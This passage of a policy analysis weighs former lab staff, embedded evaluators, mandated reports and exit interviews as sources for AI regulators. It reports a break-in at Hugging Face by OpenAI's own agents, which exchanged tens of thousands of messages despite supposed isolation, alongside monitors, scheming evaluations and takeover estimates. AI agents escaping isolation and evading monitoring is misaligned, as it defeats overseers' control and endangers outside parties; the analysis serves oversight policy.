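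Kokotajlo had left OpenAI more than two years before the break-in, so he presumably learned about it from published reports. Those reports support his account. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Kokotajlo added the interpretation that the agents' alignment scores had given no warning.

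Turner described trying to change Google from inside. He opposed a Pentagon contract that he said had no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". By his account, he sent 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed them to Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, two senior policy executives, and Google signed the contract before the two had finished evaluating them.

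Turner's account has names, a document and an order of events, so an investigator could check it, but it is one side of a dispute over which he resigned. Dafoe or Larter might say that the pages came too late, or that lawyers had already rejected similar terms. Still, nobody could have learned about this episode by testing Google's models.

The former researchers had less expertise to offer when the Council asked for policy advice. Menin asked how to balance safety against the technology race with China. Turner answered that misaligned AI was "everyone's adversary", and Kokotajlo said that America shouldn't let its own companies risk its people's lives because China might later do the same. Both positions are arguable, but having worked at a lab does little to support either. Coxon drew more on his training when he said that a proposed "kill switch" to shut down rogue AI might help in the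 short term but was unlikely to be enough later.

### The question about catastrophic risk

Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Dwyer said "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", KSAT reported. Cahill said he didn't have a precise framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Menin concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

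The table sets these answers beside estimates that individuals had given in public.

| Person | Speaking as | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Former researcher | Humanity loses control of AI, on the current path | More likely than not |
| Alex Turner | Former researcher | AI takeover | Roughly one in three |
| Evan Hubinger | Current Anthropic safety lead | AI kills all humans within a decade | Above 10% |
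| Morgan Dwyer | OpenAI's representative | Worst-case catastrophe | Doesn't know |
| Shane Cahill | Meta's representative | Worst-case catastrophe | No framework to hand |

Hubinger gave a number and still works at a lab, so having left doesn't separate the people who answered from those who didn't. The people who gave numbers were speaking for themselves, whereas a company's representative has good reasons to avoid giving one, since a figure given under oath might later turn up in a lawsuit or a stock-market filing.

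The numbers also describe different events. People can lose control of an AI system without everyone dying, and Coxon said only that losing control "could" end in extinction. There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so the estimates are judgments. Menin got more numbers from the former researchers than from the companies, but that doesn't mean only the former researchers could measure the risk.

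Dwyer's claim that the percentage doesn't matter is hard to defend. Suppose a new rule would halve the risk of catastrophe. The rule removes ten percentage points if the risk is 20%, but only half a point if it is 1%. It is worth twenty times as much in the first case, which ought to affect how much inconvenience a legislature will impose to get it.

Menin undervalued the rest of Dwyer's answer. Dwyer said OpenAI should not train models unless it can make an extremely strong case that it can keep them under human control. That standard gives a council a document to request, which the estimates from Coxon and Turner do not. The council could ask to see the written case for OpenAI's newest model and ask who judged it strong enough.

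Menin also asked about a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. According to Dugan, who covered the hearing for the Wall Street Journal, Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. The reply left open which bad things OpenAI would accept. Ya Libnan reports that Menin was frustrated at not getting direct answers about who is liable when a model causes a death or serious financial harm.

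Company representatives know what their employer wants. New York's public advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked them which guardrail they would fight hardest and why, according to a press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026), a question whose answer a former researcher could only guess. Representatives can also make commitments on a company's behalf. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta told the Council that they supported various safeguards, including third-party evaluation, and lawmakers can hold the companies to those statements.

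### What current staff can offer

Ordinary researchers at a lab have advantages that neither the former researchers nor the policy executives had. What these researchers know is only days old, and they can look things up. If an official asks whether people still read AI-written code before the lab adopts it, a current engineer can check the review records that afternoon, while Coxon can only say what he saw before September. Current staff can also ask the colleague who ran a test, or run it again.

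Someone still employed at a lab has much more to lose by answering an official's questions than they would after leaving. Their contract restricts what they can share, and much of their pay may be in shares that haven't vested. Their manager may also find out, since even an anonymous remark may identify its author on a team of six. If the company approves the conversation, the official will probably hear what the company would have said anyway. Without that approval, the official may get a candid answer but can't reveal who gave it, so others will find it hard to judge.

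Company representatives can also simply not know the answer. Lawmakers asked Dwyer about reports that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer replied that she had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether sharing information was the reason. That may be true, since labs don't share all information with all staff. But a company that picks its own witness can pick someone who doesn't know, so a legislature that wants an answer has to name the witness itself.

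Before the hearing, Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Her bill to give whistleblowers a share of the fines would not help someone whose concern doesn't involve a violation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the letter named three researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI reportedly dismissed all three after inspecting their own phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

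OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never shared the company's confidential information with anyone outside it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's rules on sensitive information cover more than what the researchers consider confidential. Their use of disappearing messages doesn't settle the matter, because it shows only that they didn't want to keep a record, and many people use that setting for gossip. Greenblatt is the obvious person for lawmakers to ask, since he received the messages and had no employment contract with OpenAI at the time.

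Dwyer had told the Council that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation for employees who report safety concerns. Those policies may not protect someone who takes a concern to an outside group. The lawmakers' letter also describes two other employees who raised concerns internally. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, they warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

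The lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight is in place. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply.

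Whatever the facts turn out to be, other lab employees have seen that they can lose their jobs over private chats with a safety researcher, and some will stop having them. That would also make well-connected outsiders less useful, because they depend on such chats. Buck Shlegeris's estimate of a 2.5-month lead, for example, relies on lab researchers talking to him. If they stop, outsiders will fall further behind, and governments will have to rely more on people who have already left the labs.

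### Four sources, four questions

The table rates how well each source can answer four questions a regulator might ask. The ratings are judgments, and they assume a researcher who left a lab a year ago, a current employee whose company knows about the conversation, an outside tester with early access to models, and a quarterly report of the kind California's SB 53 requires.

| Question | Former staff | Current staff | Outside testers | Required reports |
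|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the lab train its models now? | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| What can its next model do? | Poor | Good | Good | Fair |
| How does the company behave under pressure? | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Is a published claim true? | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |

No source is good on current training. If knowledge of training has a half-life of six months, as assumed earlier, only a quarter of what a former employee knew would still be true after a year, and they couldn't tell which quarter. Someone who left last month would deserve a much better rating. Current staff know the training methods in detail but can describe them only in general terms, because the methods are commercial secrets. Outside testers work with a finished model, from which they can learn little about how the lab made it. In an SB 53 report, a company can describe the risks of its internal models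 without explaining how it trained them, though a law could require more disclosure.

Former staff are the worst source on a lab's next model. If their facts about capabilities have a half-life of three months, about 6% would still be true after a year. Current staff have probably used the model already, and labs have some reason to let them discuss it with a government that will test it anyway. Testers with early access can find out for themselves, but they are no help when a lab withholds a model, as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. A quarterly report can be three months old. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, a lab that reported ten hours could now have a model that handles tasks of about 17 hours.

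Former staff are the best source on only one subject, how a company behaves under pressure. About 71% of what they knew about its habits would still be true after a year, and they can describe a particular decision, as Turner did. Current staff know more, but they risk the most by being candid about their own managers. Testers see only how the company treats them, for example whether it hands over a model with two days left before launch. Required reports are a poor source here because the company writes them. The House Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter didn't mention the two employees' warnings. Whether that omission misled anyone depends on what the earlier letter had asked, but it is a fair example of what companies leave out.

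An example helps with the fourth question. On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the Hugging Face break-in, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A former employee couldn't confirm this, but might point out that a replay is an easy test if the engineers already know what the attack looked like, and would ask how many false alarms the monitors raise. A current engineer could look up that number, but could share it only if the company agreed. An outside tester could run the monitors on attacks the engineers had never seen, which would come closest to settling the matter. A required report would probably repeat the 30-hour figure, but the company would have to make the claim in an official document and could face legal penalties if it were false.

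Testers can't check every kind of claim. If a lab says its safety committee reviewed a launch, running the model won't show whether the committee met, so an official needs the minutes or someone who attended.

### The case for relying on former staff

Former staff are the only people in the comparison who have seen a lab from the inside and can speak without its permission. Companies write their own reports, decide whom to send to a hearing and, where testing is voluntary, choose which models outsiders may test. If a company is hiding something embarrassing, all these sources could miss or omit it, so agreement between them would prove less than it seems to. The Council heard about the Pentagon contract from Turner, and Google's representative seems very unlikely to have volunteered the story. On this view, an official should accept somewhat outdated information to hear from a witness the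 company didn't choose.

The case for using former staff is strongest where a government can't compel companies to cooperate. UK AISI is in that position, and New York couldn't get SpaceXAI to appear even with a subpoena. Where a government can demand documents and choose whom to question, the company has less control over the other sources, so former staff have less of an advantage. Former staff also aren't fully independent, since confidentiality agreements and shares can still tie them to the lab.

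### The case against

Critics of relying on former staff could point out that Kokotajlo's best evidence at the hearing was public, so the Council could have got it from METR's report, and that Coxon's and Turner's private knowledge will soon be out of date. All three were alarmed about AI, and the Council had invited them as whistleblowers, so it had no contented former employee to compare them with. A councillor could have come away feeling well informed without knowing which statements were current or how many of the witnesses' old colleagues would have agreed.

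The objection is stronger because the US Commerce Department's testing unit has a small budget. If it pays an adviser for what they remember, it can't spend that salary on a tester, whose results another laboratory can repeat. On two of the four questions, outside testers are rated good and former staff are not, and a tester's knowledge doesn't go out of date.

These are good reasons not to treat former staff as a source of answers, but much weaker reasons not to use them to decide what to ask. Testers measure only what someone thought to measure, and a disclosure law produces only the documents its drafters knew to list. The Council's disclosure bill will work better if someone who has seen a lab's records tells the drafters which records exist.

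Out-of-date information also does less harm when an adviser uses it to ask questions than when he uses it to answer them. If Coxon is wrong about how carefully people check AI-written code, Anthropic can produce its review records, which might settle the matter within a week. If he is right, the Council will have found a weakness that tests of a finished model would probably have missed.

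## Arrangements that keep advisers' knowledge current

Suppose a former lab employee joins a government $g$ months after leaving the lab and serves for $T$ months. Averaged over the whole term, the adviser's knowledge of the lab is this many months old:

$$g + \frac{T}{2}$$

If an adviser starts three months after leaving a lab, their knowledge of the lab will be 15 months old on average over a 24-month term and 9 months old over a 12-month term. The table uses the rate at which the length of tasks models can handle has been growing, which is a doubling every four months, and the half-lives assumed earlier for training recipes (6 months) and organisational habits (24 months).

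| Term | Average age of knowledge | Growth in task length since leaving | Training recipes still true | Organisational habits still true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | about 3 times | 50% | 84% |
| 12 months | 9 months | about 5 times | 35% | 77% |
| 24 months | 15 months | about 13 times | 18% | 65% |
| 36 months | 21 months | about 38 times | 9% | 55% |

The last three columns describe the midpoint of the term. Because growth compounds, they understate how outdated an adviser's knowledge becomes during a long term. By the last month of a 24-month term, the newest models would handle tasks more than 100 times as long as the models the adviser worked with could. By the last month of a 12-month term, the tasks would be about 13 times as long.

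Short terms have drawbacks too. If an adviser needs six months to get a security clearance and learn how ministers make decisions, a 24-month term leaves 18 useful months. Two advisers serving a year each would give the government only 12 useful months over the same period, and the second would have to rebuild the first one's contacts. Under American recusal rules, an adviser who joined three months after leaving a lab would also have to stay out of most matters involving that lab for nine months of a one-year term.

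Overlapping terms avoid much of this. If two advisers each serve 24 months and one starts a year after the other, the newer one is always in their first year, so their knowledge is nine months old on average, while the longer-serving one knows how the department works. The government has to pay two salaries, though.

The formula assumes that advisers learn nothing about the labs after they leave. Several arrangements can change that.

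### Testing models before release

In pre-release testing, a lab gives a government body access to a model before the public gets it, so that testers can find out what the model can do and how its safeguards fail. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during development) since GPT-4. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with private testers. It also said it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and the versions it was considering for release.

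NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes how CAISI and UK AISI found security problems in both companies' systems. The companies then published accounts of what they had fixed. A tester who took part in this work learned what the newest models could do and how quickly each lab responded to reported problems.

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People outside the process therefore cannot tell how early labs have agreed to hand over their models or what else they have agreed to share.

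Testing models keeps advisers' knowledge of capabilities current but teaches them almost nothing about training practices. Early checkpoints help a little, because comparing two of them can show that training made a model more deceptive or more cautious, but not which part of the training did it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests on a nearly finished model come too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face well before any such test would have taken place. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't observe by running the model.

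### Whether testers stay current through the work

A former lab researcher at a testing body works on new models, so the $T/2$ in the formula should mostly disappear for knowledge of capabilities. UK AISI provides some support for this. Several of its senior technical staff came from frontier labs in 2023 and 2024, and its 2026 estimate of how fast time horizons are growing agreed closely with Anthropic's. Staff relying on what they remembered from 2023 could not have produced that estimate.

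This evidence is about the institute, not any one person in it. Former lab staff may have designed the measurements, or younger colleagues who never worked at a lab may have done most of the work. A more direct test would be to ask the former lab staff to predict each new model's scores before the institute runs the tests. If they predicted at least as well as people who had left a lab within the past few months, that would show the work keeps them up to date.

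There is no comparable evidence for training practices. Someone who left a lab in 2023 and has tested every major model since could still be describing the reinforcement learning methods of 2023. Colleagues who see how well they know current models might assume that the rest of their knowledge is just as up to date.

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff had left CAISSI, on top of its changes of director. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Officials who move from testing models to coordinating policy are in much the same position as people who leave a lab, because their knowledge of capabilities starts to go out of date when they move. The three may have more influence at the White House, but the centre would have fewer experienced people to update them.

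Because CAISSI no longer publishes its evaluations, outsiders can't check how well the remaining testers are keeping up.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. Dario Amodei promised them for Anthropic on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI that day. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

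METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, has stronger terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the details. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

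An earlier, shorter METR assessment shows what such access reveals. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedding commitment.

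METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a system card had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released.

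The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of those models, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, so he probably left before the newest one was finished. By November, a METR researcher who had never worked for Anthropic knew more about its latest models than Coxon did.

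METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but an official reading the report has to take METR's judgment largely on trust, unlike an adviser who had seen the evidence.

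### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, under the heading *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each on different terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
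| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

For a government, the most valuable part of OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Apollo is the access to training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run and read records of the model's attempts at tasks. Apollo gets training data and records of the changes OpenAI made during training. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI and should end up with a better picture of OpenAI's current training than people who left the company a year or two earlier.

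None of it will be available soon. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an early December start for the six-week pilot, so the work would finish in January at the earliest.

Critics said OpenAI had promised more. Altman pledged "employee-like access", and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

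OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme is worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Four months is a large improvement on the six days that the July investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI.

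Tomek Korbak, one of the sharpest critics, was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him this autumn. In a post that NPR quoted, he argued that auditors need to see what employees see, and that bringing them in for one narrow task defeats the purpose of embedding them. He has an obvious grievance, but he also knows from experience what the earlier investigators had to ask him for.

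### Access that a lab can withdraw

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't remove them. METR's staff are inside Anthropic by invitation, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit evaluators' access or drop their evaluations. The White House accord that the companies signed in September commits them to independent auditors, but it is also voluntary.

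Labs also have commercial reasons to restrict evaluators. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publications as late as 5 October, and that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The labs were also considering barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent any one evaluator from comparing two labs' current practices, a comparison governments need.

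METR has made a comparison of sorts between AI labs without embedding staff in them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models and some non-public information. The participants approved what METR could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

No government receives the evaluators' full findings under the terms published so far. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government that wanted current knowledge could ask for a copy, or ask a lab to let a government tester join the embedded team. The tester would need to be a public official with a duty of confidentiality, which might reassure a lab worried about leaks to rivals.

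### Reports that companies must file

Compulsory reports don't depend on a lab's goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, quarterly or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

The formula also applies to reports. If a company takes a month to prepare each quarterly summary, $g$ is 1 and $T$ is 3, so the office's information is 2.5 months old on average. In that time, the length of tasks models can complete would have grown by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 13 for an adviser halfway through a two-year term. But the summaries cover only how the company rates certain severe risks, not how it trained the models.

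The results so far are hard to judge because the quarterly summaries are confidential. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called 80 incidents of "loss of control". The best-known incident on the list, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that the state learned anything from the summaries.

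The European Union can require more information about training. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the European Commission can demand it. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to source code. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

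The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so there is little record of enforcement. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and a lab might argue that it doesn't cover a model used only in-house. California covers internal models but requires little information about training, which the EU does require. An official with access to both sets of documents would know much more than either government does alone.

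Both kinds of report need readers who can tell when something is missing. For example, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to serve as an early warning. Most officials reading the public version of Anthropic's report would probably have accepted the company's view that the models hadn't crossed it.

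METR had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data, so access explains some of the disagreement. Skill must explain some of it too, since Anthropic's own staff had the same data. Former lab staff could review such reports for a state emergency office, which probably employs few people who have trained a large model. The report would supply up-to-date facts, and the former staff would need to know what a thorough assessment looks like, which they will remember for much longer than those facts.

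### Borrowing current staff

A secondment is a temporary posting during which an employee keeps their original job, so the gap $g$ is zero. Over a six-month secondment, the employee's knowledge is three months old on average, and about 71% of what they know about training recipes would still be true at that age. Secondments from frontier labs to government testing bodies seem to be rare.

The secondee's employer decides their next promotion. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might hire them one day, and a secondee who is certain to return to their firm has a stronger incentive to favour it. The main US scheme for borrowing outside staff, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, covers universities, other governments and some nonprofits but not companies. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute also counts a current employer's financial interests as the employee's own, so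 a secondee from OpenAI couldn't take part in tests of OpenAI's models at any point in the posting, whereas a former employee's recusal ends after one year.

Rival labs would object too. A Google researcher on loan to UK AISI would sit near colleagues testing unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then return to Google. Labs that worry about METR's staff carrying secrets to competitors would probably stop submitting models.

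Secondees could still help with work that doesn't involve any particular company's submission, such as building test software or training new testers. A government could also send a former lab researcher from its testing body to work inside a lab for three months. This would update the researcher's knowledge of training practices, which testing can't do. The government might need to watch the researcher's loyalties afterwards, particularly if the lab offered them a job.

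### Interviewing people as they leave

A government could also interview many people soon after they leave AI labs, instead of relying on a few advisers' memories. No government appears to do this systematically. It would be cheap, because it would take few interviews. The imaginary lab of 1,000 staff loses about 110 people a year, so four such labs would lose about 37 a month. Interviewing one in three of them would mean about three interviews a week.

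If an interview took place every month, each with someone who had left a lab a month earlier, the information in the newest account would be about six weeks old on average. About 84% of its claims about training recipes would still be true.

The interviewer should record when each claim was last true to the person's knowledge, because dated accounts are much more useful in combination. Suppose someone who left a lab's post-training team in March says that two people reviewed every change to the reward scores, while someone who left the same team in September says that an AI system did. Either account alone might mislead an official, but together they show that the practice changed and roughly when. The person who left in September might also know why. A single adviser can't tell which of their facts are out of date, but officials can often find out by comparing a series of dated interviews.

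Interviewing former employees of several labs lets a government distinguish one company's habits from the industry's. If people from three labs independently say their lab cut short the same safety test before a launch, a regulator would do better to write a general rule than to investigate one firm.

The interviewer should also choose whom to approach rather than wait for volunteers. In the worked example, 85% of the leavers who spoke publicly were deeply worried about AI, compared with 10% of staff. If the government contacted all 110 leavers, and 75% of the worried ones but only 45% of the others agreed to talk, about 27% of those interviewed would be deeply worried. That is still well above the share among staff, but the interviewer would also hear from about 40 people who left for a better salary, a new city or a change of subject, and who could describe what worked well.

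Some former staff would refuse to discuss their work because of confidentiality agreements. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, but it wouldn't cover someone describing an ordinary training method. Governments could ask labs to agree in advance to a list of subjects that former staff may discuss with a testing body in confidence. Labs that have already let METR interview their employees would find it awkward to decline.

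The timing of an interview matters most for people who are moving to a competitor, as most of Google DeepMind's recent leavers did. Once they start the new job, their employer's lawyers will want a say in what they tell a regulator, so an interviewer has a better chance of getting answers in the weeks between the two jobs.
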